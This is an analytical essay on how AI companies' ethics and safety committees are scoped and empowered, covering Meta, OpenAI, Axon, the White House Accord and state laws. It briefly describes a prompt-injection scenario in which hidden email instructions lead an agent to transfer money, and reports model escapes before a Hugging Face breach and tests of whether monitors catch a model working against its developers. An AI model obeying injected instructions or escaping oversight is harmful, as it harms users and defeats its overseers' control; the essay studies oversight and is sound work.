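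Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But NPR's documents showed that the company was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later called NPR's account a mischaracterisation. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He described a process in which people write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and software applies them, sending a project to a person if it raises an issue the rules do not address.

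In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation, mostly those of people who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks (The Week, *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, 2025, citing the New York Times). Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had made the results more accurate and reliable. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Protti wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most cases AI does a first pass and experts check its accuracy, and Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default".

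Sherman's account and NPR's can be reconciled. People may well write every rule, but the software applies those rules to facts that the product team supplies. If a team doesn't realise that its feature will appeal to children, it will answer the question about children wrongly, and the software will apply the wrong rules even though it is working correctly.

The figure of 90% isn't alarming in itself, since the narrow screen in the example also keeps 886 of 1,000 projects away from the committee. But at Meta's scale, small error rates add up. If software settled 27,000 of 30,000 reviews a year and one in 1,000 of those projects was serious, 27 serious projects would go ahead without human review. Protti does not report how often the software misses a serious risk. Meta could estimate this by having experts review a random sample of projects without seeing the software's answer, since experts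 who see it first may simply agree with it.

### Ethics or safety?

Large AI companies often separate "safety", which covers dangerous capabilities and models that escape control, from "ethics" or "responsible AI", which covers discrimination, privacy and similar harms. The division is reasonable because the work requires different specialists, but it can leave some cases that neither group reviews.

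A chatbot that makes lonely teenagers dependent on it, but can't help anyone build a weapon, is outside the remit of a group like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It may also treat every demographic group equally and protect its users' privacy, so a fairness and privacy review might not catch the problem. Microsoft has a Sensitive Interactions Policy for this kind of harm, with extra safeguards for young people. In a company without one, the group reviewing dangerous capabilities and the group reviewing fairness and privacy might each assume that the other was dealing with it.

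Published policies often leave unclear who is responsible for which risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies. Ten scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead, but nine scored 25% or less for stating who is responsible for each risk. Only G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, had a management committee dedicated to risk. These grades are for published documents, so a company with a low score may have clearer arrangements in practice.

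One committee could cover both subjects and call in different experts for each. If a company prefers two committees, it needs a rule for handing cases over. The committee that first receives a case should keep it until the other accepts it in writing.

### Harm from many small decisions

Suppose a team makes 40 changes to a companion app over two years, and each increases the time people spend on it by 1%. No single change would trigger a review, but together they increase the time by about 49% (1.01^40 = 1.49), for example from two hours a day to almost three.

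Changes that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. For example, one team might let an agent read its user's email while another lets it make payments. A fraudster could then send an email with hidden instructions that get the agent to transfer money. Microsoft observes that the risk of such systems increasingly depends on how developers combine models, tools and permissions.

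The committee can't review every small change, but it can review important products once a year and compare each with the version it last approved. It can ask for an earlier review if a product gains the ability to spend money, contact strangers or act without confirmation. Product teams already measure how long people use an app, so the information for the comparison should be easy to get.

### Military customers and partners

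A remit that covers only models and products will miss many important contracts, because a company can sell an army the same model its committee approved for schoolteachers. Schuett and colleagues include military partnerships among the subjects on which an ethics board could advise directors, and mention Project Maven, Google's work with the US Department of Defense. They warn that such partnerships could increase risk, for example by leading to AI in nuclear weapons systems, but do not consider them inherently bad.

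Nobody voted for the committee, which is a good reason for it to leave defence policy, including how an army uses AI, to elected governments. But the company still has to decide whether to sell its model to an army, and it knows better than the customer how often the model makes mistakes. The committee can reasonably ask whether a model that misidentifies one vehicle in 50 is fit to recommend targets.

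Secrecy makes these cases difficult because members may not be allowed to see the details. The committee could approve types of use in advance, treating translation and spare-parts ordering differently from surveillance and target selection. For secret contracts, one or two members with security clearance could check that the actual use belongs to an approved type. Contracts with other companies need a similar check if the partner may resell the model, because the final customer could be one the committee would have refused.

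### Legal, privacy and security teams

A product team that has to fill in separate forms for lawyers, privacy officers, security staff and an ethics committee will soon start copying answers from one form to the next. Meta is combining its reviews partly for this reason. Sherman described a "one-stop shop" that would first cover privacy, AI governance, the protection of young people, and safety and security, and might later add accessibility and copyright.

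Combined reviews also reveal conflicts. A company may want to keep conversations longer to investigate abuse and protect children, while its privacy officers want to delete them quickly. If each department reviews the product separately, the product team may receive two incompatible instructions, or hear only from whichever department answers first. An ethics committee is well suited to settling such conflicts if both options are legal.

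If departments share a single form, one wrong answer can mislead all of them at once, which removes much of the benefit of having several departments review a project. A sensible compromise is for the team to answer each question once and for every department to decide for itself whether the project needs a closer look. Lawyers should still settle questions of law, and security staff should choose how to protect the servers. The committee should step in when two departments disagree about a risk to outsiders, or when all of them have approved a project that still looks likely to hurt someone.

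### A sample remit

The remit below is for a company that develops frontier models and builds products with them. It assumes that the company clears datasets, forecasts capabilities and gives standing approval to routine experiments as described earlier.

| Decision | Always reviewed | Reviewed if triggered | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hazardous data; private data put to a new use | The owner or licence is unclear | Other sources |
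| Training runs | The high end of the forecast is above a capability threshold | Total training has doubled since the last review | Routine fine-tuning |
| Internal use | First wide use of a much more capable model | The model gains internet access or can edit code | Other new tools |
| Releases | First outside access; publication of weights | A harm trigger applies, or the company relaxes a safeguard | Minor updates |
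| Experiments | Hazardous work without standing approval | An agent does something nobody can explain | Work under standing approval |
| Publications | Papers that contain a working method of attack | An author or reviewer asks for a decision | Other papers |
| Customers | Weapons, policing and intelligence | A harm trigger applies, or the customer may resell the model | Other custom systems |

Five further rules apply to every row:

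1. The team states the facts, and someone who does not report to the team's managers classifies the project.
2. Parts of one product count as one project, and the company adds up training, users and spending across them.
3. Any employee can refer a project, and the committee can call in anything on the register.
4. A project in the first column waits until the committee has decided. The committee has five working days to take up a triggered project, and sampled projects continue during the review.
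5. Only the committee can change the triggers, and it publishes the changes to all staff with its reasons.

The deadline in the fourth rule keeps a slow committee from holding up ordinary work. But an overworked committee could let a serious project through by missing it, so the committee should report every missed deadline to the board of directors.

If the company has 1,000 projects a year, the committee might review 20 that always require review and another 80 that meet a trigger. At ten hours each, these reviews would take 1,000 hours. The committee could then spend two hours on each of 50 projects from the remaining 900, bringing the total to 1,100 hours, slightly less than the narrow screen needs.

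The sample will catch few serious projects directly. If there are four among the 900 that nobody examined, a random sample of 50 has only about a 20% chance of including even one. The sample is more useful for checking the triggers, since each project in it represents 18 of the 900. If the committee finds a serious one, it should search the rest for similar projects and rewrite the trigger that missed it. It could also sample more heavily from teams that never refer anything and from projects just below a threshold, where it is most likely to find a project that someone has split up or described as less risky than it is.

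## Can the committee stop a decision, and do such committees work?

An ethics committee can stop a decision if the company has a legal duty to obey the committee, or if ignoring it would do the company too much harm. Its chances depend on whether it has a binding vote, independent information, protection from dismissal, and the ability to go public. Few committees have all four, and each is less effective without the others.

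A committee with a binding vote can refuse a release, and management has to comply, but small procedural rules can weaken the vote. For example, a committee of ten might need a majority of all its members to stop a release. If only seven attend, six of them have to vote to stop it, so two who disagree can let it go ahead. If the same majority were needed to approve the release, absences would delay it instead.

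The committee can object only to problems it knows about, so it needs information that management hasn't selected. Schuett and colleagues expect management's reports to be too positive and whistleblowers' reports to be too negative. They consider internal auditors and outside assessors the most objective sources, and suggest that some committee members also attend project meetings.

Members who work for the company risk their careers when they oppose it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct. A company should never be able to remove a member because it disliked a decision. If members can also publish their objections, management has to consider how the public and its staff would react if it overruled them.

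Even clear legal authority can fail if staff won't accept how it is used. OpenAI's board had clear authority over the chief executive, Sam Altman, and in November 2023 it dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, left the board. Former directors have since testified that they raised concerns about OpenAI's safety processes, according to Courthouse News. The dispute was also about honesty and management, so it is an imperfect test of safety oversight, but an ethics committee normally has less formal power than those directors had.

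### Why an internal committee can rarely bind its company

A contract needs at least two parties, but a committee of employees is part of the company it reviews. Schuett and colleagues therefore think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal committee's decisions legally binding. The committee has to rely on good relations with management or the directors.

An external board can be a separate legal entity that signs a contract with the company. The contract can require the company to follow the board's decisions and set penalties if it doesn't. It can also let the directors overrule the board, perhaps only by a majority as large as the one behind the board's decision. But the worst legal consequence of breaking the contract is having to pay, and a company that expects billions from a new model might accept that.

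When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board in practice that could make binding decisions. Meta pays for several years in advance through a trust, which funds a separate company that contracts with the board's members. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice, and the board's annual budget is $20 million. These arrangements make it hard for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome ruling. But cancelling a model could cost Meta far more than restoring a deleted post, which costs it almost nothing. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose a board with that much power, and the law may also limit how much authority a company can give away.

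### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish a report on its discussions. Employees petitioned Google to remove one member, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said on Twitter that he would not serve. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

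The council never reviewed a project, so its failure is weak evidence about whether outside advisers can influence a company. It does show how much depends on the first appointments. Schuett and colleagues suggest leaving these to a formation committee with enough time and expertise.

Axon, which makes tasers and police body cameras, had an external board that worked for three years. It had 11 members, held two official meetings a year and published two annual reports. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. In June 2022, without first consulting the board, the company announced plans to develop taser-equipped drones for schools, and nine members publicly resigned.

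Axon paused the drone project within days of announcing it. The resignations and the public criticism probably both contributed, though an outsider can't tell how much each mattered. The members had some power without a binding vote because they could go public. But they could do so only once, and they did it after Axon had chosen and announced its plan. A company that loses a critical board can also replace it with one that reviews less. Later in 2022, Axon set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

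### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee included Sam Altman and could only make recommendations. In September 2024, OpenAI replaced it with one without him. The new members were Zico Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*.

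The committee gained a stronger legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and could have objected, because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Each made OpenAI accept conditions before the change went ahead.

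In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the nonprofit, not the company. The nonprofit and the company would sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar conditions.

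This partly solves the legal problem that Schuett and colleagues describe. The nonprofit and the company are separate legal entities, so one can hold a contractual right against the other. California's attorney general receives the contract, and a court in San Francisco would hear disputes about the memorandum. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

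The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also served on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit. Paul Christiano's appointment that month seems to meet the condition, since TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board. The California memorandum also does not limit the reasons for which the nonprofit may remove a committee member. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before reducing the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't mention needing the attorney general's consent.

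The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that when the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter has since provided some evidence. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model. He said that its questions or requests for data before a final review had led to delays many other times, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, and Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial, also reported the formal delays.

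Kolter spoke under oath, so his testimony is much better evidence than a company's blog post. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI respects the committee, or that the delays it asked for caused the company little trouble. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

Information may be a bigger problem than authority. As chair, Kolter receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are told about safety and security, but this doesn't help with problems the directors haven't heard of. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the escapes that preceded the Hugging Face breach. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to support the committee, whose members all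 work part-time. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field, so the few committee members have to rely on summaries of their findings.

The contract is still secret, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Kolter takes a broad view and told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns were not just existential. Fortune gives a chatbot that harms people's mental health as an example of a release the committee could stop. But if the company defined "safety and security" narrowly, the committee might never see such a chatbot.

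| Body | Binding vote | Independent information | Protection from dismissal | Going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | No | Never tested | None in practice | Planned reports |
| Axon's first board (2019–2022) | No | Limited; not consulted about the drones | Unclear | Annual reports, then resignations |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Yes, on posts | Partly; Meta supplies much of it | Fixed terms, funding through a trust | Publishes its decisions |
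| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, under an unpublished contract | Little known staff of its own | None in the California memorandum | Rarely; mainly Kolter's testimony |

### The researchers who wrote to OpenAI's committees

Committees also depend on employees who are willing to tell them about problems. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The three researchers then published an open letter to the company's board members, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, asking OpenAI to protect open discussion of safety and preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models.

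OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement, which Financial Express reproduced, OpenAI referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It agreed with the researchers that keeping models open to monitoring would take a commitment from the whole industry.

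The researchers deny mishandling information. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had lost her job for accessing an executive's inbox. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she reported it at once. According to the letter, Korbak believed he was following company policy when he talked to outside evaluators during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working on monitoring models with the support of board members and executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three deny telling The Information about model designs that are harder to monitor.

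Outsiders can't settle this, because OpenAI keeps the evidence private and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, especially if the company is still writing its rules during an emergency, as the letter says OpenAI was.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts. If so, the committees will hear less from employees. OpenAI's public reply came from its research leaders, not from any of the committees that received the letter. A better procedure would have someone outside management, such as a nonprofit-only director, review the dismissal of anyone who works on safety before it takes effect. That person could see the confidential evidence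 and then state publicly whether it supported the company's reason. This would delay some justified dismissals by a few days.

### What the outside assessors may see and publish

Outside evaluators could give a committee information that doesn't come through management. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Zvi describes this as a pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's, and argues that the agreements OpenAI signed on 16 November fall well short of it.

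The terms differ between the four organisations. Apollo Research will publish two reports. One covers what training rewarded, and the other covers tests, internal use and whether monitors would detect a model working against its developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

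Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan to continue for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence release decisions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. METR can choose its own priorities within OpenAI's largest RL run, but it had proposed a broader survey that included internal incidents.

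These are useful investigations by organisations that know the subject, and OpenAI was not legally required to allow them. Their main omission is that they will not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. An assessor could find that a model behaves well in training without discovering that a manager had skipped a required review. The Safety and Security Committee is well placed to fill this gap because it could commission that check itself and receive the full report before anyone at the company requests cuts.

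Balesni has described watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised more. Such bargaining is a weakness of any arrangement in which the company sets the terms. A committee with authority over safety could settle these disputes, so auditors would not have to bargain with the managers whose work they were assessing.

### The White House Accord

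On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
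3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator tests the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives both sets of reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

In December the companies and the administration agreed on dates. The companies are to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They will "aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, and they committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls in place by the same day, Reuters reported.

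Under the fourth layer, every signatory would have a committee of directors with at least some responsibility for safety. Directors are harder to dismiss than employees, and an outside auditor's reports would give them information that didn't come from management. But the Accord doesn't specify who counts as independent, what the auditor must test, or what the committee must do about a serious problem. Companies don't have to publish the audits. A committee could comply fully by meeting once and reading a favourable report from an auditor its company chose.

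The Accord is also voluntary and carries no penalties. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the Accord says only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". For now, the binding rules in the United States come mainly from the states.

### State laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company's internal governance ensures that staff carry it out. The law also requires an anonymous channel for employees to report dangers, with regular updates to the company's directors, and it protects certain employees from retaliation. It does not require an ethics committee or give anyone inside the company a veto.

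The law's effect therefore depends on what each company promises. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Penalties could run into millions of dollars, which gives a company a reason to keep its promises but also to promise less. Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the document written for the law, for promising less than the older Preparedness Framework. The new document doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold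 or whether its safeguards are sufficient.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Developers must publish a safety framework that covers internal governance, and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois goes further with SB 315, and Crowell & Moring single it out as the state that requires safety audits. Those audits would give a committee there evidence that the company could not decline to collect. In October 2026 California also passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. This addresses one of the Accord's gaps, because it would make it harder for a company to present a friendly consultant as an independent auditor.

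A company could easily use these laws to strengthen its committee. If its published framework says that no frontier model will be released without the committee's recorded approval, releasing one without it would break a promise that California can enforce. This is a way around the problem that Schuett and colleagues identified before these laws existed. The company could later amend the framework, but it would have to do so openly and give its reasons.

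### How consistently do committees decide?

A committee with real power could still make bad decisions. There is little systematic evidence on AI ethics committees' decisions, but researchers have compared those of IRBs, which all follow the same federal rules.

Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of IRB Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research*, followed one observational study through the IRBs of 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Thirty-one boards required a full review and ten allowed a quicker one. One exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify, and another rejected it as too risky. Two of these boards picked at random would have only about a 56% chance of having treated the study the same way. The process took the researchers' staff about 4,680 hours, or 109 hours per clinic.

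IRB chairs also disagree about what is risky. Shah, Whittle and colleagues (2004) surveyed 188 of them for *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards for Pediatric Research?* For an allergy skin test on children, 23% considered the risk minimal, 43% a minor increase over minimal, and 27% more than a minor increase. These differences matter because the rules allow much less research on healthy children when the risk is more than minimal. The chairs agreed more about a single blood sample, which 81% considered a minimal risk.

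These results apply only partly to AI companies. The studies compared boards at different institutions, whereas a company's single committee would see all of its cases, so researchers there could not get a different answer from another board. But IRBs had decades of practice, detailed rules and familiar procedures to judge, such as skin tests. A committee judging a new kind of agent has much less experience and guidance to draw on, and may well be less consistent. Neither study shows which boards were right, and consistency would not show it either, because a committee that approved everything would also be consistent.

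A company can measure its ethics committee's consistency by splitting it into two panels and giving both the same 20 past cases. Suppose each panel approves 16, and they agree on 14 of the 20, or 70%. That is barely better than chance, because two panels that each approved 80% of cases at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The committee should then write down how it decided the disputed cases, so that it can treat later ones the same way.

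### Ethics washing and false reassurance

Critics argue that companies use ethics boards to look responsible and avoid regulation. Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for companies that do the same with ethical principles. The charge is plausible because a committee costs far less than delaying a model, and the public can rarely see what the committee does.

Testimony from AI companies partly supports the critics. At a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin asked representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to commit under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer answered that the company would not release models it did not consider safe, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad ante el Concejo* (2026).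 That answer leaves the judgement with OpenAI. Dwyer also said that OpenAI had delayed launches before and would again, and conceded that self-regulation was not enough.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced this in an essay and said that holding models back had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause shows that a company can accept such delays for safety without a committee forcing it to. But a chief executive with the power to announce a pause can usually also end it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects to relying on a few executives' discretion and thinks a safety regime should not depend on who is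 in charge.

The charge of ethics washing is strongest against a committee that has never delayed anything. Kolter's testimony weakens the charge against OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but the company could answer it much better by publishing what the committee delayed and why. Counting only refusals would be unfair, since a good committee may persuade teams to fix a problem before any vote. A record of changes that teams made at the committee's request would also be useful evidence.

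Even a sincere committee can make a company less safe if it does only quick checks and other teams relax, as Schuett and colleagues fear. Suppose a safety team working alone misses 10% of dangerous flaws. Once a committee exists, the team relaxes and misses 20%. If the committee catches 30% of those, 14% of all flaws still get through (0.2 × 0.7), which is worse than having no committee. In general, if the team's rate of missed flaws rises by a factor of r, the committee has to catch more than

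1 − 1/r

of the flaws the team misses before it does any good. If the rate doubles, that is half of them. If it rises by a quarter, it is only a fifth.

So the case for an extra layer of defence depends on how much it weakens the others, which a company can influence. The company can hold the safety team responsible for every flaw it misses, even those the committee catches. It can also keep the committee's sample of cases secret until the team has finished its own assessment, so the team doesn't know in advance which projects the committee will review.

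The company can use the same cases to estimate how many flaws both groups miss. On a sample of projects, the committee's experts would look for flaws without seeing the safety team's findings. If the team finds 18 flaws and the experts find ten, including eight that the team also found, the two groups have found 20 in total. The experts found eight of the team's 18 flaws, or about 44%. If they also found about 44% of all the flaws, there are about 22 or 23 (18 × 10 ÷ 8), so two or three remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to notice the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones. The two flaws that only the experts found are direct evidence that the second review was useful.
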